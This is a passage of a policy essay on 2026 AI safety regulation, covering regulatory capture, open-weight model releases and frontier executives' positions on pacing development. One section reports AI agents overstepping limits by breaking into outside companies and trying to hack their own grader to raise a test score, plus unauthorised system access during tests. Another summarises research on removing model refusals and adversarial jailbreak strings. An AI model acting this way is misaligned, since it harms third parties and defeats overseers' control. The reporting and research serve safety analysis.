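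Experts mentioned agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Examples included telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and offering voluntary policies as the starting point for law. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews. Most experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and the interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047, but that fight went much as the experts had feared.

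A later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), searched 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025 and identified 249 similar cases of capture. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The study shows what kinds of influence companies use, but it cannot show how common capture is, because news articles tend to cover conflicts.

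Anthropic has faced both this accusation and the opposite one. In August 2026, Sacks accused it of wanting rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily follow them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October safety advocates objected to a federal bill the company had drafted, because the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company said it would revise the draft.

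### An awkward argument for a large company

If a rule protected the largest AI companies, they would probably support it. But OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic was the only major developer to publicly back SB 53. Either the others misjudged their own interests or they expected the laws to hurt them more than help them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of regulatory capture, concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades.

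The argument that rules shield the largest companies from competition is especially awkward when a large company makes it against a rule that binds only large companies. Meta, for example, would be saying that a law harms its smaller competitors by raising Meta's costs and exempting them. That could be true if the burden reached them indirectly, but Meta would have to explain how. A startup or an investor in startups can make the argument without this difficulty, but neither can say that SB 53's revenue threshold was set to benefit large companies.

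Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency deserved more suspicion. An agency that licenses developers can keep new ones out, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines. Under the FAA-style system Amodei proposed in 2026, a regulator would judge whether a model was safe, whereas the Board decided whether the public needed another airline. Congress ended most of the Board's control over entry in 1978, and many new airlines started while the FAA's safety rules remained. An AI regulator should have no power to consider whether the market needs another developer.

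### What the argument justifies at ten percent

Weaker competition adds to a rule's cost, C in the earlier inequality. Suppose American customers spend $500 billion a year on AI and a safety rule lets developers charge 10 percent more. Over ten years, customers would pay an extra $500 billion. That is about 2 percent of the $24 trillion that cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point is worth to Americans, and much of it would be a transfer from customers to companies rather than a loss to society. If the rule instead cut the risk of a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 by the same amount, the benefit would be $92 billion, and higher prices could be a good reason to reject the rule.

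Concentration could also increase the risk of catastrophe. Sacks objects that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", and Amodei should take this seriously, since his own estimate of catastrophe probably includes a lasting dictatorship. If a rule cut other risks by half a percentage point but left so few developers that the chance of such a dictatorship rose by more than that, it would do net harm. This could conceivably happen if the government licensed only one or two companies, but it is very hard to believe that a law making five to eight companies publish safety plans would have that effect.

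Amodei argues, however, that commercial rivalry makes companies less careful, so someone who shares his view might welcome fewer companies developing frontier AI. That makes it hard to dispel suspicion of his motives, because a rule that limits competition could both reduce the risk and increase Anthropic's profits.

Exempting small companies to preserve competition also reduces safety. Suppose a rule would remove 5 percent of a 10 percent risk of extinction if it covered everyone, but exempt developers account for a fifth of the risk. The rule then removes only 4 percent of the risk, and the lost safety is worth about $4.8 trillion to Americans. A revenue threshold is a poor way to identify dangerous developers, because a well-funded one can train a powerful model before it sells anything. Someone who expects a 10 percent risk should prefer to cover every dangerous model and have the government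 pay for small developers' tests, which would largely solve the problem of fixed costs.

The capture argument is also a good reason to be careful about who makes the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who know little about a fast-changing technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. Amodei has said he supports Hassabis's idea of a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. Such a body could hire experts quickly, but it would need leaders and funding that AI companies could not control.

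Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants AI regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. He objects to letting the AI industry police itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race. Someone who expects a ten percent risk can consistently agree with him, and can also oppose a licensing scheme that large companies designed or a threshold that catches startups. Fear of regulatory capture is consistent with opposing every binding rule only if no regulator could be independent enough to do more good than harm. Even then, leaving safety to the companies would give them the influence that makes capture a concern.

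## Would rules harm open research and open-weight models?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, provide some of the cheapest competition for the largest AI companies. Meta, Nvidia and others argue that strict rules would stop developers from releasing such models, which would hurt researchers, security teams and small companies. In the earlier inequality, this harm is part of C. Some supporters of open-weight models also think AI is more dangerous when a few companies control it, which is a claim about e.

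### Why some duties fit open-weight models badly

A company that sells access to a closed model runs it on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, block a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), other people hold complete copies, and the developer can do none of these things to those copies. If a law required the developer to monitor users or recall a dangerous model, it could not comply for the copies other people hold.

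Users can also remove the safeguards. Anyone who runs a model themselves can leave out a separate filter. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is only slightly harder to undo. In 2023 researchers reversed most of that training in a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

The final text of SB 1047 addressed part of this problem. Its shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model took over responsibility for the result. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care that exact copies and cheaper adaptations would not cause a critical harm. Because removing safeguards costs so little, a careful developer would have had to assume that somebody would do it.

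LeCun objected in 2024 that if developers were liable for what other people did with their models, they would stop releasing them, which would hurt startups and university researchers. He was right that the bill put more pressure on open releases than on closed ones. But it would mainly have blocked models that could help cause mass casualties once someone removed their safeguards, as it was intended to do.

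A developer that plans to release a model's weights can still meet other duties, such as publishing a safety plan, testing the model before release and protecting the weights from theft until then.

### Meta's case for openness

Zuckerberg made the best-known case for open models in a July 2024 essay published with Meta's Llama 3.1. He argued that businesses wanted to control their own models instead of depending on a supplier, and that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them. He also argued that large institutions would have access to the same models attackers used, and more computing power to run them. He added that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights.

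Openness also suited Meta commercially. Because Meta makes most of its money from advertising, "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue," Zuckerberg wrote in a passage quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*. Fortune (2026) adds that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers' work while its rivals earned more from selling access to closed models.

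A year later Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Neither complaint is specific to open weights. The French company Mistral, which also releases open-weight models, signed the code, so openness alone does not explain Meta's refusal.

The AI Act already exempts truly open-source models from certain documentation duties, but models that pose a systemic risk must meet every duty whatever their licence (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

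### The July 2026 letter

The argument returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of such models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026) also reported growing speculation about wider restrictions on open models.

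On July 24 a group of companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories gave four main reasons:

- Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without paying to train one.
- Competition among developers lowers prices and spreads the benefits of AI.
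- Customers keep control of their data and do not depend on a single supplier.
- Outside researchers can find faults, and defenders can study the same abilities that attackers use.

They added that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". But they acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them on release and altered versions are hard to trace. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which resembles the argument for waiting for evidence.

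OpenAI signed the letter late, so reports differ on whether it was a signatory. The original 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz. That Friday, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI had signed by Saturday, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Google joined the same weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

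By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but still does not include Anthropic.

Lichtenberg (2026) notes that OpenAI's signature was a surprise, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. But signing did not contradict OpenAI's June proposal for compulsory federal tests, because the signatories opposed banning open weights and did not object to testing models before release.

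#### Anthropic's response

Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals and would protect companies like his from competition.

His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI. Such a government could keep its model secret, so a rule about open weights would make no difference. His second fear was misuse and AI that does not reliably do what its developers intend. He thought open weights might increase this second danger, because safeguards are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the model after release.

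He repeated his June call for mandatory tests of the most capable models, open or closed. He wanted tests to determine whether a particular open model was too dangerous, and acknowledged that the system would work only if it included China.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he said, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it could take years.

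The letter mentions cybersecurity repeatedly but never biological weapons. Its argument about defence is most convincing for software, because a company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. A vaccine takes much longer to develop, make and distribute, even if researchers have the same model as the attacker.

### What Meta now releases

Meta's policy has changed since Zuckerberg's 2024 essay. In July 2025 he called for caution about open releases (Fortune, 2025), and Meta then kept its next main model, Muse Spark, closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Meta has since mixed open and closed releases.

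| Date | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Open weights |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Glimmer, a small model derived from Muse Spark | Open weights |
| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable series | Closed |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, with limits on commercial use |

Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta therefore accepts that a model can be too dangerous to release openly, and its disagreement with Anthropic is largely about who should decide when that is the case.

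In the August 2026 Meta essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. He said Meta's board would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. But he also described Meta as founder-controlled, which makes the board a weaker check than an outside regulator. He suggested that companies share partly trained models with the government, and he opposed any policy that would delay American releases by even a month.

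Muse Spark Open shows why outside review would be useful. Before adding safeguards, the company judged that the original Muse Spark's chemical and biological abilities had probably reached Meta's "high risk" category. Six months later, the company released an open-weight version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports extra safety training, strong safeguards and results that met the company's own thresholds for release.

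Meta may well have been right. But if users can undo the training that makes the model safe, the important test is how dangerous the model becomes after skilled people have tried to do so. A model that never learned the dangerous material would be safer to release than one that only refuses to discuss it.

### What open weights have helped people do

Open weights have enabled useful safety research. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made the models obey harmful requests. They needed the weights to calculate the strings, but many of the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

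In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that whether a model refused a request depended largely on a single pattern in its internal activity. When they removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. The finding helped researchers understand how refusal works, but also gave anyone with a model's weights an easy way to switch it off.

Other research may make open models safer. In 2025 researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the material, though it could still use information supplied in a prompt. Amodei also points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts.

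Much of this research used models far smaller than the frontier models of its time, so rules that covered only the most capable models would have barely affected it. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger models, but a developer can let selected researchers study those models on its own computers. Researchers would have less freedom than with a public release, and the developer might exclude its critics, so a law that restricted the release of weights should also guarantee researchers access.

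#### Evidence from cyberattacks

The evidence on cyber defence is mixed. Zuckerberg pointed out that the AI company Hugging Face had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. This shows that defenders benefit from open models, but a single case cannot show that they benefit more than attackers do.

In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It said the attacks cost less largely because attackers combined hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API reseller sells access to a model that runs on someone else's computers, so the attackers were misusing closed models too.

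The agency also said the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no new capability. Its report is good evidence that cheap AI makes ordinary attacks faster and more common, but it does not show how much of the increase in attacks came from open models, or that any open model could cause a catastrophe.

#### How far open models lag

Open models usually trail the best closed ones, so defenders have some time to prepare before a new ability becomes freely available. The earlier estimates put China's leading models, many of which are open, four to nine months behind the American frontier, with a wide gap in hacking ability.

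A lag of a few months between closed and open models supports both sides. Developers of closed models can often warn governments before an open model has the same dangerous ability. But a closed model's safeguards protect the public for only a few months if somebody else then publishes an equally capable model without them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that restricting access will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. It recommends regulating what a model can do and the risk it poses, whether or not its weights are open.

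### Why permanent release calls for earlier testing

Suppose a company discovers, two months after releasing a model, that its tests missed a dangerous biological ability. The company can withdraw the model if it is closed, but if the weights are public, the danger lasts until society has better defences, which might take four years. If the chance of a successful attack is 0.1 percent each month, the total chance is about 0.2 percent for the closed model and 4.7 percent for the open one.

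The difference is smaller if another developer would have released an equally dangerous open model anyway. If that happened nine months after the first release, publishing the weights would add only seven months of danger and raise the chance of an attack by about 0.7 percentage points. For a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, avoiding that increase would still be worth more than $100 billion, at the value per life used earlier. A few months of testing would cost far less than that, unless it delayed unusually large benefits.

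Every developer can point out that someone else would soon release a similar model. If they all act on this reasoning, dangerous models spread even though each company adds only a little to the risk. This is a reason to adopt a rule that covers every developer and to seek an agreement with China, where many of the strongest open models come from.

Zuckerberg reasons differently about biological weapons. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and that governments should focus on controlling physical materials. If harmful examples emerge, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". Controlling materials is sensible whatever happens to AI. But a company that changes its strategy after an attack cannot take back the weights it has already published, so waiting for harm is riskier with open models than with closed ones.

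### Rules on papers, weights and applications

The phrase "open research" can refer to scientific papers, published code or downloadable models. A rule about one need not affect the others.

A rule restricting the publication of research papers or methods could do great damage, because scientists need to check and build on one another's work, and a government would have to judge how dangerous an idea was before anyone had used it. An executive who opposes SB 1047, SB 53 or the EU's AI Act to protect scientific publication is objecting to a restriction that none of them contains.

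A rule on releasing weights is much narrower. It can ban release outright, as SB 1047 would have done for models that posed an unreasonable risk, or it can require tests first and let developers release most models. Amodei's proposal takes the second approach, although a model that failed its tests could face a ban.

A third option is to exempt open models or research. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research and partially exempts open-source models from its documentation requirements. Exempting small models would reduce safety only slightly. Exempting every open-weight model would leave the rule without authority over some models that nobody can withdraw after release, and a company could escape the rule by publishing a model too dangerous to sell.

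Meta's latest release, Muse Spark Open, may not qualify for the European exemption. EU guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to obtain separate permission, and Meta says its terms allow "many developers" to use the model for free, which implies that others cannot.

### Misuse or concentrated control

Zuckerberg thinks the greater danger is a superintelligence controlled by a few people, companies or governments, or by no human at all. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He thinks the same is true of cybersecurity. The comparison works where each side can counter the other, but one person's superintelligent biology expert cannot undo an attack by another person's expert.

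Open weights also protect only partly against concentrated power because, as Amodei argued, whoever has the most chips can do the most with those weights. Zuckerberg himself writes that a self-improving AI might use its computing power so efficiently that it became stronger than everyone else combined. An open model several months behind would be a poor defence against it.

Meta's release policy weakens its argument further. If safety depends on spreading the most powerful AI, Meta should open its most powerful models, but it keeps those closed. It sells access to them, which spreads their use more widely than secrecy would, but it can withdraw that access. A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) supports open models as a defence against hacking, but says only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI that Meta designed.

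Still, concentrated control is a real danger for someone who counts a lasting dictatorship as a catastrophe. Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at ten percent, with seven points for misuse and three for such a dictatorship. A rule on releasing dangerous weights that removed a tenth of the misuse risk would lower the total by 0.7 points. It would do net harm only if it raised the risk of dictatorship by more than 0.7 points, an increase of almost a quarter. If the proportions were reversed, the rule would remove only 0.3 points, and an increase of about 4 percent in the risk of dictatorship would cancel the benefit.

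A person who expects a ten percent risk can therefore consistently oppose a ban on open-weight models if they fear concentrated power more than misuse and believe that open models do a good deal to prevent that concentration. They would find it much harder to consistently oppose testing the most capable models before release. Tests would leave most open models available and reveal which ones were dangerous while someone could still act on the results.

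Most of the argument's leading advocates do not face this problem, because they do not accept a ten percent estimate. LeCun and Andreessen dismiss the danger, and Zuckerberg is surprised that so many AI developers talk of "doom". Musk is the exception, since he has given an estimate that high and SpaceX signed the letter. The letter opposed banning open weights, so signing it was consistent with both his estimate and his support for SB 1047.

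## What did executives support once they said the dangers had arrived?

Several of the reasons executives give for opposing safety rules imply that they would support rules under certain conditions. An executive who says rules should wait for evidence implies that enough evidence would change their mind, and one who says Washington should regulate instead of the states implies that they would accept a federal law. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several frontier developers said AI was becoming dangerous enough that development should slow down. Their requests to legislators after that are a fair test of whether those reasons had guided them.

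### The July statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about using AI to automate AI research. They saw a real risk that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for doing so.

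Almost half of the signatories, including Amodei, worked at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. The signatories wanted a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to slow it yet, so the CBS News headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* goes further than they did. Fortune (2026) suggests that they may have chosen careful wording because of the political climate, since the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models under few clear rules.

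Altman was in Washington that week to meet officials. He had recently said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI had already proposed federal legislation in its June blueprint. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one part of it as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into national law. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI also backed California's SB 53 and asked the state to go beyond reporting and require monitoring of models during development. Two years earlier, OpenAI had told Wiener to leave frontier safety to the federal government, but it now accepted a state rule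 even though Congress had still not passed a federal frontier safety law.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Altman changed his tone after a security breach that OpenAI's models had caused. To get a higher score on a test of hacking ability, a group of AI agents broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Altman called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training.

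Amodei adds that the targets were unrelated to the agents' task. The agents tried to hack the program that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But he argues that a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that every developer should behave as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic had found four cases in which its own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

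The agents were taking a test that rewarded hacking, so their behaviour is less surprising than it would have been during ordinary office work. It is still strong evidence that developers could not keep such agents within the limits of a task. In June Amodei had written that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon, and by September he had a real example.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

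On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The incident was one of his two reasons. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to control the results. His plan had three steps:

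1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Getting rival countries to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

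Anthropic firmly committed only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Evaluators can tell the public that a company is going too fast, but they cannot make it slow down. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators will stay independent if they earn a fraction of what the company's employees earn, because they may hope to join the company.

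#### Did slowing down make little sense in 2023?

Amodei objected to the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, saying it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He wrote that studying the weak models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This argument is reasonable when applied to research on controlling AI, but it gives no reason to have postponed binding rules as well as a pause. Governments could have trained evaluators, agreed on thresholds and passed laws without a deceptive model to study. They could have done this while development continued, so a pause might have been a wasteful way to gain the time. Some of the institutions that Amodei wanted in 2026 were missing because nobody had built them in the previous three years.

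### How Altman and Musk answered

The same day, Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Two days later he welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI", but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation to act. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that OpenAI had begun writing safety cases, which are explicit arguments that a project is safe enough, before training runs that it expected to make its models much more capable. Altman said older company policies had focused on releasing finished models and had not covered development.

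If the danger is close, it makes sense not to wait for Congress, because even a fast law takes many months. But a company that writes its own safety case can also decide whether the case is good enough. Altman's offer would therefore make OpenAI safer if the company's judgement was sound, but it would not affect a competitor that declined to follow.

Musk replied, "Dario is right". He had criticised European regulation at a G20 meeting days earlier. A person can want AI to slow down and still think Europe's rules are a bad way to achieve it, but in his post Musk did not name any rule he would accept instead.

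#### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a pact to develop products more slowly could look like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation may discourage companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this clearly benefits the public. A Lawfare article calls a coordinated pause the sharpest form of the problem. It quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

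Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would have to permit the talks but not take part in them. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption either. A company can introduce safety cases and outside evaluators alone, but an agreement to limit the speed of development, the second step in Amodei's plan, is much more likely to need an exemption. A law that set the same limit for everyone would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. Executives who say that competition prevents them from slowing down therefore have a strong reason to ask for a binding rule.

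### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and six companies signed an accord on what the president calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the White House meeting, and that the administration was considering whether to make the framework binding.

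Signing the accord is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believed. Meta signed it, though Zuckerberg is surprised by talk of doom, and so did companies whose leaders put the chance of disaster at ten percent or more. Companies could sign without accepting any outside enforcement, which is attractive both to executives who fear AI and to those who mainly fear regulation.

Soon afterwards, Politico asked Altman how OpenAI's view of new rules differed from Anthropic's. He replied that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He said that preventing every scam and major hack would require severe restrictions on access, and he thought people would do far more good than harm. In his view, people should accept "bounded risks" that they understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk".

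The distinction between bounded and catastrophic risk is sound, because only a very large possible loss can justify a very burdensome rule. But it is hard to tell which kind of risk a model poses before the harm has happened. The damage from the Hugging Face incident was bounded, yet Amodei treated the incident as an early sign of catastrophic harm. Altman's principle needs a test that separates the two kinds of risk and someone with the authority to apply it. OpenAI's blueprint would have had a federal body run such tests, but without the power to stop a release. Altman had also opposed compulsory approval.

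### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Amodei had gone further than Altman by proposing that the government be allowed to block dangerous models. But the confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, was weaker than his proposal.

Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department. A judge in Washington could then halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

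The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws.

The word "imminent" was a bigger weakness than the size of the harm, since Politico found that the wording on harm mirrored California's laws. In the earlier example of an open model with a missed biological ability, the chance of a successful attack was 0.1 percent a month, or 4.7 percent over four years. If the attack would kill as many Americans as Covid-19 did, the expected loss is about $870 billion. Yet a judge might never consider the attack imminent, because it would almost certainly not happen in any given month.

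The bill's imminence test also resembled the one in the deterrence model that Anthropic proposed in July 2024, when it thought the risks were still a year or more away. Anthropic drafted the bill after saying in June that the risks had arrived, but the bill limited government power in much the same way.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress and arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive despite its long reputation for promoting safety.

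#### Anthropic's explanations

Anthropic's description of the bill changed over the following weeks. At first, a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals the company had advocated since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then wrote that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the June proposals in legal language. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic eventually wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new. Stanciuc reports that the company also called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

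In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He acknowledged mistakes in the process.

Cimino's explanation accounts for some omissions, such as the lack of a speed limit on self-improving AI, but not for the imminence test, because Amodei had already proposed in June letting the government block any model that posed unacceptable risks. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept, even if it would prefer something stronger. A weak draft can therefore lower what legislators aim for.

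### The November proposal

On November 30 Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with terms much closer to those of June and in some respects stricter. He outlined five elements of a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the details, which the table compares with Anthropic's two earlier proposals.

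| | June essay | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Third parties | Registered evaluators without a licence | Government agencies or third parties they license |
| When the government can act | The risk is unacceptable | A catastrophe is imminent | The model is too capable for its safeguards |
| What it can stop | Release | Release or use | Release or an internal training run |
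| Who decides | A regulator like the FAA | A judge | A qualified agency |

Developers would have to assess a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, since thieves can steal an unreleased model. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power companies use to improve their models, but now preferred thresholds based on capabilities, which reward a company for making a model safer. He also asked for a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions like those companies had faced earlier in the year.

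Amodei also reversed the draft bill's approach to state laws. He wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another passage, in which Amodei rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety and asks for regulation as well. Anthropic's 2024 proposal had relied mainly on liability.

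#### Voluntary delays

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also voluntarily postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei called this a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

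Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

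Häggström assumes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two, and a single year would take 26 waits. Each wait would also delay progress by less than 14 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Amodei presented the waiting period as an experiment and a small first step. It may be useful as a test of the procedure, but it does little by itself to reduce the risk.

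Altman and Brockman published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. According to Parekh, they called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. But they gave government no role and proposed no means of enforcement.

### The earlier reasons compared with what followed

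The table sets some of the executives' earlier reasons beside their later positions.

| Executive | Earlier reason | Condition it implied | Was it met by December 2026? | What he then backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Strict rules should wait for evidence | Signs of concrete danger | Yes, by his own account | Power to block releases and training |
| Amodei | A pause would help adversaries | Shared limits, or a lead big enough to spare some time | Partly: no shared limits, but he thought the lead was big enough | A legal speed limit, but no pause |
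| Altman | Washington should regulate, not the states | A federal safety law | No | SB 53, and compulsory federal tests |
| Altman | Rules should not slow companies down | A good reason to slow down | Yes, by his own account | Voluntary slowing, with no power to block a model |
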